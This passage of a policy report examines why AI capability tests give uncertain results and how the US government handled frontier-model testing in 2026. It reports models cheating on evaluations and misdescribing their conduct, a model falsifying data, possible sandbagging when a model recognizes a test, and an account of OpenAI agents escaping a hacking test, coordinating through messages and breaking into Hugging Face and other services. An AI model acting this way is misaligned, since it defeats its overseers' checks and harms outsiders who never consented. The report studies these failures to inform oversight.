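The intervals for the two Mythos Preview versions overlap from 31% to 60%. Overlap doesn't prove that the versions are equally good, but comparing them directly doesn't show that one is better. If they were equally good and finished nine times between them, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 37% of the time. The newer version was also the first model to finish Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which gave UK AISI another reason to think it was stronger.

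Suppose a law barred the release of any model that could complete such an attack more than half the time. With ten attempts, every result from 2 to 8 completions leaves 50% inside the interval, so the outcome would depend on who had the burden of proof. The government would need at least 9 completions to show that the model was over the limit, while the developer would need no more than 1 to show that it was under. A model with a true rate of 30%, well under the limit, would score that low only about 15% of the time.

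Under the same rule, the 30% model would pass about 59% of the time with 30 attempts and about 99% of the time with 100. But UK AISI allows up to 100 million tokens per attempt, so 100 attempts could use 10 billion tokens to test one model on this one exercise.

A model that fails every attempt in a test may still be able to do the task. A model that succeeds 10% of the time has about a 4% chance of failing 30 times in a row (0.9<sup>30</sup>). Solving (1 − *p*)<sup>30</sup> = 0.05 gives an upper bound of 9.5% on the success rate, slightly below the Wilson figure of 11%. At a 10% success rate, an attacker who could try ten times would have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. To bring the upper bound below 1%, a tester would need to see about 300 failures in a row.

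All these figures assume independent attempts under the same conditions, and they account only for chance variation between attempts. Ten attempts at The Last Ones measure how well a model attacks that network, while a law would be concerned with networks in general. UK AISI had only two exercises of this kind at the time of its May report. Greater access to a model can reduce the chance variation somewhat. Charnock and colleagues noted in their work on external access that testers get steadier estimates if they can see the probabilities a model assigns to its possible outputs.

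### When testers miss a model's best performance

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) gives a philosophical definition of a capability as something a system would reliably succeed at if it "tried". By that definition, a failed test doesn't show that the capability is missing, because the tester may have used a poor prompt, given the model the wrong tools or stopped too early.

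Mythos Preview was still improving on UK AISI's network exercises when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens. For a separate set of shorter hacking tasks, UK AISI sets a limit of 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over several years, and it acknowledges that this understates what the models can do. The low limit makes sense for tracking a trend, but a regulator would be wrong to treat the resulting score as the most a model could do.

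Refusals cause a similar problem, because the way testers score them can determine whether a model reaches the level for concern. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical knowledge needed to make a biological weapon, with an expert baseline of 80% as the level for concern. Astra scored 63%, but it had refused or only partly answered many of the questions. When OpenAI counted all of those as correct, the score rose to 90%. Leaving them out, as the nonprofit SecureBio did with refusals in its own biology tests of Astra, would give about 86%.

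Testing a version without refusals avoids much of this difficulty, but it doesn't guarantee the highest score. On a test of predicting how changes to a protein affect its function, Astra scored 0.40 and a version built to refuse nothing scored 0.35. OpenAI reported the higher figure and described all its evaluations as a lower bound on what the model might do.

### Faulty tasks and cheating

Contamination can make a model look more capable than it is. It occurs when the model has already seen a task or its solution, usually in its training data. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, the browser-hacking test that the Center used on GLM-5.2, and OpenAI thought contamination might have inflated the result. On one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled another known flaw and used that instead. OpenAI then built a version of the test using only flaws disclosed after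 Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than its predecessor and found two previously unknown flaws, which showed that its ability was real even though contamination had made the original score unreliable.

The task itself can also be faulty. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, models had to pick out working proteins from groups of five without knowing how many worked. Some versions of the model inferred the number from a label the designers had left in the software. OpenAI has retired the test.

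In a CAISI post from late 2025, Maia Hamin and Benjamin Edelman examined cheating by models in the Center's past evaluations. They defined cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the tester has built it. The two main forms they described were finding the solution somewhere the tester didn't intend and satisfying the automatic scorer without doing the intended task. Using an AI tool to search transcripts, the Center found successful cheating in at least 0.3% of its logs for Cybench, 4.8% for its internal version of CVE-Bench, and 0.1% and 0.2% for SWE-Bench Verified, with one figure for each form.

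Those rates are far too low to explain the 29-point gap between GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3.1 on CVE-Bench in 2025. But a rate of 4.8% could change the order of models as close as GPT-5 and Opus 4, which were about one point apart. If the law set a limit on scores, the same rate could also put a model that scored near the limit on the wrong side of it.

Models try to cheat more often than they succeed. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, reported that every model the institute had checked for cheating sometimes tried to cheat on its hacking tasks. The rate for GPT-5.4 was 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. A setup error made one task impossible, and the model's efforts to get around it set off a security alert at UK AISI. More capable models did not consistently cheat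 more often, which led UK AISI to think that cheating depends a great deal on how a developer trains a model.

Asking models whether they had cheated was a poor check. The models UK AISI questioned about their conduct did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. They often didn't mention it in their written reasoning either.

### When a model recognizes a test

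A model may recognize that it is being tested and behave differently. This matters most for tests of propensity, which measure what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. A model that recognized a capability test could also, in principle, deliberately underperform.

Apollo Research spent three days testing GPT-6 Astra for deception and sabotage, and OpenAI published its findings. In one simulated research task, the model falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs. The sample was large enough to make that rate precise, with a 95% interval of about 0.11% to 0.27%. More runs would have narrowed the interval without making the result more useful, because the model may have suspected it was being tested. Across Apollo's tests, Astra's reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in 41% of samples at one setting and 51% at a higher one, and these figures omit any cases in which it had the thought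 without stating it. Given these mentions and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about the model either way.

Recognising a test can also make a model look worse. In a UK AISI simulation, Astra attacked computer systems outside the limits of its task. Astra often considered in its reasoning whether the setting was simulated, and UK AISI could not tell how much this had influenced its actions. If Astra attacked only when it correctly concluded that the targets were fake, the test would be weaker evidence of what it would do to real ones.

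### Running out of hard tasks

Testers call a test saturated when the best models complete nearly every task. It can still show that a model has at least a certain ability, but not how much more the model can do. OpenAI has retired CVE-Bench for this reason, about a year after the Center used a version of it to show a difference between American and Chinese models. Only six tasks in UK AISI's set of shorter hacking tests would take an expert eight hours or more. The newer Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even with the low token limit.

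METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, encountered both saturation and cheating when it examined OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of software task the model can complete with a 50% success rate. It measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software setup, so its estimated time horizon depended on how METR scored the cheating.

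| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest. When METR left out the cheating attempts, it had no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The Decoder reported that only five of METR's 228 tasks take 16 hours or more. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

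METR still concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It relied on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI progress. That was reasonable, but a company disputing a regulator's decision could fairly point out that METR's own test had not settled the question.

### Ways to make results firmer

One response to this uncertainty is to act before a measurement reaches the danger point, as OpenAI did with Astra's biological abilities. The model was above the company's level of concern on three of four tests, though two of those three may be saturated. On the fourth, about correcting laboratory procedures, it scored 45% even with refusals counted as correct, below the 54% level of concern. OpenAI applied its stricter safeguards as a precaution. A regulator could build in a similar margin, but others would bear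 the burden. The example of the 30% model above shows how often a cautious rule can stop a model that is under the limit.

Repeating a test reduces the effect of luck, and testing throughout a model's life catches changes in the model. Mythos Preview's results, for example, improved between checkpoints with no new product launch. Having different testers use different tasks also helps. The Center found GLM-5.2 level with Claude Opus 4.6 on hacking, and UK AISI reached the same result with its own set of shorter tasks. Such agreement is better evidence than the same number of extra runs at one institute, because two institutes are less likely to share a faulty task. Agreement would not help much if both had missed the same ability.

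Reading transcripts is the most direct remedy for cheating. CAISI recommends combining human review with AI tools, closing loopholes, and stating clearly which tools and sources a model may use. UK AISI manually reviews transcripts for every capability evaluation it publishes and says that, to the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating has affected those results. It expects this checking to get harder as models improve and worries that fast release schedules will leave too little time for it.

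Testers can also look inside the company. METR pointed out that fewer signs of misbehavior in a future model might mean only that the model had learned to avoid detection. It said outsiders would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to rule this out, which an ordinary test before release does not provide. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes continuous assessment by outsiders with much the same access as employees.

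The two trials so far were small. In March 2026, one METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several unknown weaknesses. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigators could not query the model involved, and they had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting such assessments.

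A regulator could also judge a developer's whole safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A developer whose model scored high on a hacking test could still make that case by showing that its safeguards work and that it will notice misuse. If the model scored low, the developer would need to show that it had tried hard to bring out the model's hacking ability. This is closer to how METR reached its view of GPT-5.6 Sol, and it avoids putting too much weight on one interval.

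A safety case also gives the developer more influence, because the developer writes the argument and holds most of the evidence. Under its agreement with METR, OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR said that none of its conclusions changed because of OpenAI's review, but it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Officials reviewing a safety case would need enough expertise to find the weak points in an argument written by people who know the model better than they do.

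### Decisions that present tests can support

Current tests are strong enough to support decisions that depend on showing that a model can do something. If a model produces a working attack and a reviewer confirms that it didn't cheat, that is good evidence of a dangerous ability, even when most attempts fail. Better elicitation or more attempts could reveal further ability but could not invalidate the finding. An official could reasonably use the finding to ask for a repair, require stronger safeguards or limit access, and then check whether the same attack still worked. Tests can also support comparisons between models when their results differ widely and the test conditions are the same.

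A test result cannot show that a model lacks a dangerous ability. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), an international statement of research needs, judged that tests were "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour". The 2026 edition noted that the worst behavior testers find is typically only a lower bound on the worst a model could do. It also cited warnings from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI that their own evaluations had not ruled out harmful biological, chemical or cyber abilities.

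Some abilities may go unnoticed because nobody has tested for them. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) compared benchmarks with the risks that concern European regulators and found no questions on evading human oversight, self-replication or AI research. Specialist testers such as METR examine some of these, but a mandate that relied on standard benchmarks could miss them.

After a clean result, an agency could certify only that one version of a model, with specific tools and a specific budget, failed a specific set of tasks a certain number of times. It would have to test again when the developer changed the model.

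## The voluntary framework of 2026 and the government's informal power

In June 2026 President Trump ordered a second voluntary testing system, led by the Treasury and the security agencies and separate from the Center's agreements with developers. Before that system was ready, his administration held back models from Anthropic and OpenAI by other means. American developers are therefore not required to have their models tested, but they cannot be sure the government will let them release those models.

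### Executive Order 14409

Trump had planned to sign a broader order on May 21 but put it off, saying he disliked "certain aspects" of it. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* that Trump postponed it after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders. The version he signed on June 2 cut the government's time with a new model from 90 days to 30, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR. BGR's Sean Cooksey called this "a minor win for the tech industry" and thought the rest of the order was much the same as earlier drafts.

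Most of the order concerns defending computer networks. Section 3, which deals with new AI models, gave agencies 60 days to develop classified benchmarks for a model's "advanced cyber capabilities", with a threshold above which a model would count as a "covered frontier model". In the same period, they also had to design a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to such models.

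The definition depends only on cyber ability. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall outside it, although the Center's remit includes both dangers.

Under the text in the Federal Register, the framework was to let developers do the following:

- ask the government whether a model still in development is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for "up to 30 days" before releasing it to "other trusted partners";
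- work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days end when the partners receive the model, which may be some time before the public does. Thirty calendar days contain about 21 working days, close to the 20 that are appropriate for most evaluations under the European code of practice. But 30 days is a maximum, so a developer could offer a week and still stay within the order's terms.

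Three departments lead the work: the Treasury, the Department of War (the Defense Department's secondary name since 2025) through the National Security Agency (NSA), and Homeland Security through its cybersecurity agency, CISA. The director of the NSA decides which models are covered. NIST is one of several bodies that the lead departments must consult, and the order does not mention the Center, the government's main office for testing AI models. The NSA is a reasonable choice for judging hacking ability, since it can use secret knowledge of real attacks. It is odder that the Treasury has a larger formal role than the Center in designing a testing framework.

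The same agencies also want to use the models. On June 5 Trump issued a memorandum directing national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service. An agency that finds a model unusually good at hacking may want both to use it and to keep it from the public.

Section 3 ends by stating that it does not authorize any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore cannot use Section 3 to create a licensing system, but the clause does not rule out blocking a model by other means, and Section 5 preserves whatever powers agencies already have under other laws. The law firm Wilson Sonsini pointed out that the clause "does not speak to export controls".

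### Export controls on Anthropic's models

In the same month, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring an export license for its Mythos and Fable models. Export control law lets the department impose this requirement on a single company by letter, without first publishing a rule.

An export control formally restricts what goes to foreigners, but this one had a wider effect. The Congressional Research Service described the administration as "requiring Anthropic to suspend access" to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, and Transformer wrote that the model went offline. Neither explained why an export control would have this effect. The reason may be that a company selling access over the internet cannot reliably tell its foreign users from its American ones.

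The Center seems to have tested the model only days before it went offline. Its head at the time, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. According to Transformer, Politico listed seven officials in the first discussions, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, but not Fall. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday.

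Transformer attributed the decision to a "war of influence" among people with access to the president, including Sacks, Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, several business leaders and, to a lesser extent, Commerce Secretary Lutnick. Bessent and Wiles then pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on reopening access, while Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council argued for terms closer to what Sacks wanted. Commerce later lifted the restriction.

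Transformer concluded that the Center's evaluations had little influence on any of this. Its article argues for a stronger Center and relies partly on anonymous sources and other outlets' reporting, so its account of who persuaded whom is less certain than the main events. The department used a legal power within weeks of an order that had promised a voluntary approach. No public test result showed what the model had done to justify the restriction or what had changed when access resumed.

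### The delay of GPT-5.6

The administration also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and then approved it, although no law requires such approval. The authority behind the delay is much less clear than in Anthropic's case. According to TecnoAndroid's Italian news report *Intelligenza artificiale, test segreti di Trump in tribunale*, OpenAI reportedly made a private agreement with the government to limit its most advanced models to partners the government selected. The report does not specify whether the agreement covered GPT-5.6. If it did, the delay may have depended on OpenAI's consent and needed no legal power.

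That consent would not have been entirely free. A company that had seen Commerce restrict a competitor's models would have good reason to accept a delay, especially if the alternative was a restriction of unknown length.

METR, an outside tester, evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June but did not settle its time horizon. OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 lists several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found, as does Anthropic's document for Mythos and Fable. Transformer noted that neither document lists a vulnerability found by the Center.

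This is weak evidence that the Center found no faults, because it could have reported them privately. Transformer also wrote that the administration stopped the Center from publishing its model assessments in June. The Center still released its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 in July, so the ban cannot have been complete, but no comparable report on Mythos, Fable or GPT-5.6 has appeared. Without one, outsiders cannot tell whether officials followed the Center's findings, overruled them or never read them.

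### The framework that nobody published

The agencies finished the framework on schedule, by August 1. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before a White House briefing, and that people expected the framework to mirror evaluations already under way. The White House never released the text. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that participants did not have to publish results or disclose that they were taking part. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said his company submitted GPT-6 Astra.

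Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued four agencies on September 1. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* reports that a White House spokesperson defended the secrecy by saying that material could be unclassified without the government "broadcasting" it to everyone. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration still declined to produce the key documents.

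The refusal did reveal a little. On October 30 the government gave the nonprofit an index describing 30 records, totaling 60 pages, that it was withholding in full. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), a summary by a small news site, gives the main entries:

| Record | Length | Date | Main grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 pages | July 31, 2026 | National security, another statute, internal deliberation and legal advice |
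| Draft executive order on AI security, including discussion of legal authority | 7 pages | May 24, 2026 | Internal deliberation and legal advice |
| 28 messages telling AI developers which trusted partners the government had cleared | 46 pages | June 25 to September 17, 2026 | National security, another statute, confidential commercial information |

The framework is therefore quite short. Officials were already clearing partners for early access to a covered model more than five weeks before it was finished. The partners came from confidential customer lists submitted by developers, so the companies proposed at least some of the names, but the government decided which ones to clear.

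The draft order is the only record the government cited for its legal authority, both for the framework and for GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for reports of software vulnerabilities. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Protect Democracy's page on the case, Allen (2026) complained that officials had set up the process without "legal authority of any kind". The government needs no special statute to invite companies to share a model, so the complaint goes too far if the process is really voluntary. It is stronger if a company that declines can expect its release to be blocked.

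Several reports suggest that the framework covers only a few developers. Politico's sources said vetting would apply to top-tier American products and exempt cheaper software, according to Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*. Allen described the framework as covering models whose code is not public. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that the preview had largely left out open-source developers. Excluding open models would leave a large gap, because a developer cannot recall model weights that people have already downloaded.

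Writing in Semafor, Reed defended the secrecy, or at least saw less harm in it than most critics did. He accepted the comparison with medicines and cars, for which secret safety tests would seem absurd, but thought the science of AI safety was too immature for any agency to certify a model as safe. He thought the framework was useful in practice because it gives the government a head start on new hacking abilities, which it has good reason to keep private.

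This is a good argument for hiding the test questions and some of the results, but not for hiding the definition of a covered model, the timetable or the procedure for choosing partners. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* made a similar distinction and warned that people could attribute approvals to favoritism and refusals to political hostility. Secret criteria also leave a company that was treated fairly unable to prove it.

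### The White House Accord

The administration's next step was an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which Trump and six companies signed on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) described it as voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court would enforce it. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that Vice President Vance used the occasion to praise working with AI companies rather than regulating them.

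According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech news report, the companies promised to introduce robust internal controls to monitor what their AI can do, create internal teams for this work, cooperate with independent outside auditors, and set up an independent committee to oversee the teams. Administration officials met the companies on December 3 and agreed on dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

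| Date | What the companies agreed to |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form the internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a process for controls that monitor models, including for unexpected access to computer systems |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls in place, and "aim to" hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

The companies at the meeting were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with the Center, did not attend.

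The accord covers some problems that a test before release would miss. An auditor who stays with a company can watch how its models behave during training and internal use, and several of the worst incidents of 2026 happened during those stages. The accord's effect depends largely on details the White House has not settled in public. Each company hires its own auditor and writes its own minimum standards, and the auditor is due to start a month before those standards are due. None of the December milestones requires a company to show the auditor's findings to the government or to delay a model that fails. If the auditors are weak, the main consequence will be embarrassment, and only if someone makes the weakness public.

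### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, Trump announced an AI task force that he called the Super Intelligence Force (CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026)). Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are Emil Michael, a defense undersecretary; Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office; and Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* lists Vance, Bessent and Wiles among the members and Sacks as an outside participant, so several of the people who argued over Anthropic's models in June now take part in a formal body on AI.

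The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on October 15. It has 120 days from that date, until February 12, 2027, to report on the risks of AI and on how much responsibility the federal government should take for them, according to The Business Times' *US task force to report on AI risks and government oversight*. According to the Wall Street Journal, the charter treats industry as the main manager of risk and asks for ways to strengthen the federal response under existing powers. Officials can extend the task force or hand its work to an agency.

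*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes three pieces of work that began in October. The president's science advisers are to write a report covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". Clayton and Cairncross run a working group on the accord. Michael is building a system for developers to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The White House said the meeting did not cover new laws or rules.

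In the same week, the task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late notification or "inadequate corrective action". Their first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. They named no deadline for reporting such an incident and no penalty for missing it. Companies may comply anyway, because the leaders include the head of the agency that can sue them for unfair practices and a senior official at a department that buys their products.

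By early December, the clearest result was the timetable for the accord. The science advisers' report and the main 120-day report had not appeared. On November 5, the Justice Department had announced its own task force to coordinate criminal and civil enforcement involving AI and serve as the department's contact with Clayton's group. The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* lists guidance on companies' compliance measures among the task force's duties, though the emphasis is on people who misuse AI or steal American technology.

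The Center's place in this arrangement is uncertain. Transformer wrote in the summer that the Center would reportedly play a "crucial" role in the voluntary standards. In November, *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that officials had asked the Center's leaders to report informally to a White House office. Either change could give the Center's findings more influence than they had in June, but neither obliges anyone to act on them.

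### What the voluntary system leaves undefined

No company has to take part, but a law firm writing on Mondaq suggested that participation might prove nearly mandatory, because a company that stays out risks national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. That pressure is strongest on large companies with government contracts and much to lose. It would have less effect on a small developer that the government has never briefed, and hardly any on a foreign one. The Congressional Research Service also warned in July of gaps if major developers declined to take part or officials defined covered models too narrowly.

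The order also does not define what would count as failing. The NSA's threshold determines whether a model is covered, which only brings it into the early-access process, and there is no second threshold at which a developer should delay, repair or withdraw the model. The law firm Linklaters' note *New US AI executive order favors tech innovation while prioritizing security* warned that developers may not know exactly what would make a model covered, because the benchmarks are classified. After Mythos went offline and GPT-5.6 won approval, a third company could not have used the two cases to work out how to prepare its own model, because it could not know which differences between them had mattered.

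Several parts of the government share responsibility for the decision. The NSA's director designates covered models, a group of agencies and White House officials helps choose the trusted partners, and Commerce can restrict exports. Mondaq's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* noted that the order contains no criteria for selecting the partners, although that choice determines which banks, utilities and software companies can start fixing their weaknesses first. In June the president's circle appears to have made the real decision on Anthropic. Some discretion is useful in an emergency that no rule anticipated, but an official who never has to give reasons can also use it to reward or punish a company. Allen made this objection, citing the administration's earlier retaliation against an AI company that had refused to drop limits on how its technology could be used.

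A developer that disagrees with a decision has few ways to challenge it. Section 5 of the order creates no rights enforceable against the government, and the export control statute exempts Commerce from most of the general law that companies use to challenge federal agencies. Courts can still intervene in some cases. TecnoAndroid reported that a judge had ruled against Trump's earlier attempt to blacklist Anthropic. But that case concerned a formal government action. If a company privately agrees to hold back a model, as OpenAI reportedly did, there may be no decision to appeal, and customers and competitors may never learn why the release was late.

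## The case for a testing mandate and the case against it

Under the 2026 arrangements, a developer can decline a test, and officials can delay a model without giving reasons. A testing mandate would take away the developer's choice. Whether to impose one depends on how good the tests are, how companies behave without a mandate, and what a government might do with the extra power.

### Why voluntary testing might not be enough

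Developers know much more about their models than outsiders do, and they choose how much to tell. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, pointed out that until recently governments learned about a new model only when its developer announced it or chose to notify them first. The Center's agreements have helped with models that companies plan to release, but much else goes on inside a laboratory. In September 2026, The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* reported that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website that spring and turned it into a bulletin board for other agents. Company officials had known for weeks and kept quiet. A mandate could also help when the developer doesn't know about a problem, because somebody would have to look for it.

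Competition discourages caution, because a company that waits for test results may lose customers or investors to one that doesn't. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development of AI capabilities. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed with him, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*. If they meant it, a rule binding all four companies would let each wait without falling behind the others. Companies do sometimes slow down despite competition. OpenAI delayed some of its largest training runs that summer, but only after its agents had broken into another company.

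Companies can also withdraw their promises. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages dangerous capabilities, had included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026, Semafor reported. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Other promises are so loose that a company would hardly need to withdraw them to avoid testing. In the safety policies quoted by Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic and Google DeepMind promise outside testing "as appropriate", and OpenAI promises it "when available and feasible". A statute could be much firmer, although governments change their minds too. The executive order behind the 2023 reporting duty lasted less than 15 months.

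Another argument for a mandate is that much of the harm from a model would fall on people other than its developer. The developer earns the revenue, while a hospital or a water company might suffer an attack that the model makes possible, so even a well-informed and fairly careful developer would test less than the public would want. This argument also supports making developers pay for the damage, and WLRN noted reports that a draft Senate bill would make them legally responsible for mitigating their models' harms. Testing is better than liability where the damage could exceed what a company can pay, or where nobody could trace it to a particular model.

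Testing before release matters most when the release is irreversible. A company can switch off a model on its own servers but cannot recall open weights. Yet the administration's voluntary framework leaves out open-weight models, according to Mint's *Trump accuses Congress of seeking to regulate AI industry ‘out of business’*. Belfield noted that thieves can also take a model, which is a reason to examine some models before anyone plans to release them.

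Five Democratic senators made a more commercial case in a letter to President Trump, asking for a law that would make safety tests permanent for the most advanced American models. They argued that "opaque, case-by-case restrictions" would make Chinese models look more predictable to customers. After the administration's treatment of Anthropic in June, a company might well prefer a compulsory test with published rules to a voluntary one without them.

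### Who has asked for binding rules

OpenAI had resisted regulation but changed its position in 2026. In August it asked California to add requirements to the state's AI safety law, a request that Fortune (2026) described as a break with the assumption that companies always prefer fewer rules. On September 9, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, set out the company's case for compulsory national rules in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). He wrote that AI laboratories "largely set their own rules" and that the prospect of AI speeding up its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments".

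Lehane wanted common tests, independent assessment and clear rules for reporting incidents. He also wanted governments to agree on when development should slow or stop. His list did not include government approval of every release. An earlier OpenAI blueprint called for the Center to carry out compulsory evaluations of the most capable models, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*.

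Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, has argued that voluntary testing cannot replace national security oversight. MeriTalk reported his call on November 17 for mandatory government reviews of powerful models before deployment.

Belfield, then at Cambridge, made the case earlier, drawing on 2023 work by Markus Anderljung and others. He proposed starting with four duties: to notify the government of a large training run, to describe the security around it, to report on large data centers and to share safety results. Each duty could become stricter as models became more capable. Notification, for example, could become a risk assessment and eventually a requirement for approval before training. Sharing results could become a "release gate", at which a regulator decides whether the developer may deploy the model.

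Belfield's plan depends on AI progress continuing to require enormous amounts of computing power. If it does, a regulator can find the important projects by their size and leave everyone else alone. He acknowledged that the plan would be much less attractive if methods that need less computing power caught up.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents built on OpenAI's models escaped a hacking test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role on July 21. The test, ExploitGym, requires an agent to attack a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI had reduced the models' tendency to refuse hacking tasks and did not apply the filters it uses on public products. The agents had no direct internet connection, but they could install software through Artifactory, an internal package store with limited internet access.

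The table follows OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), except for the June 27 alert, which comes from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 to 26 | During training, left messages for one another in Artifactory and used it to reach the internet | An internal team noticed some of this in late May |
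| June 26 to 27 | Gained administrator access to Artifactory | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff let the evaluation continue |
| July 4 to 8 | Crashed Artifactory through heavy use, then regained internet access after the repair | Opened a security incident on July 5, rebuilt Artifactory and resumed its hacking evaluations |
| July 10 to 13 | Found exposed Hugging Face credentials, took over servers and collected more passwords and keys | Had not yet detected the break-in |
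| July 19 to 21 | Gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | Received another alert, began stopping the evaluation, linked the activity to Hugging Face and went public |

Hugging Face had detected the intrusion itself and announced it on July 16, three days before the alert that led OpenAI to investigate. The agents also got into a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing service, and used four accounts on other services. None of these outsiders had agreed to take part in OpenAI's test.

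The agents were mostly trying to cheat. Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the agents' message board came from those 198. Most of the agents already had the correct flag. Their messages show that they expected the grader to reject a flag obtained by cheating, so they kept looking for the intended solution. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check how they had found the flag, and the break-in didn't raise their scores.

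The incident mostly involved unreleased models, as accounts of it often say. OpenAI attributed the main break-in to Internal Model 1, a research model it had never intended to release. But agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also reproduced one of the attacks and copied private evaluation data into a public dataset. Sol was OpenAI's latest publicly available model when the company disclosed the incident, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says its own AI models broke out of testing* (2026).

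Nearly all of this detail comes from OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research investigated separately, but with limited access. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who favors much stricter AI rules, wants Congress to question company staff under oath because he thinks the public still doesn't have the full story of how the agents took over the research cluster.

### A trigger that would have caught it

A duty to test models before public release would not have applied to Internal Model 1. It could have applied to Sol, but only to the version OpenAI offered to customers, not the one used in this evaluation, which had its refusals reduced. METR, an outside tester, had found in June that Sol was unusually prone to cheating, a tendency that also drove the break-in. No rule required OpenAI to tighten its internal controls in response.

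Gottheimer's bill, as MeriTalk describes it, would require a review before a model is first released or is deployed after a substantial change. It would probably not have covered Internal Model 1 either, unless "deployment" included use inside the company. A mandate could use any of several other triggers for review.

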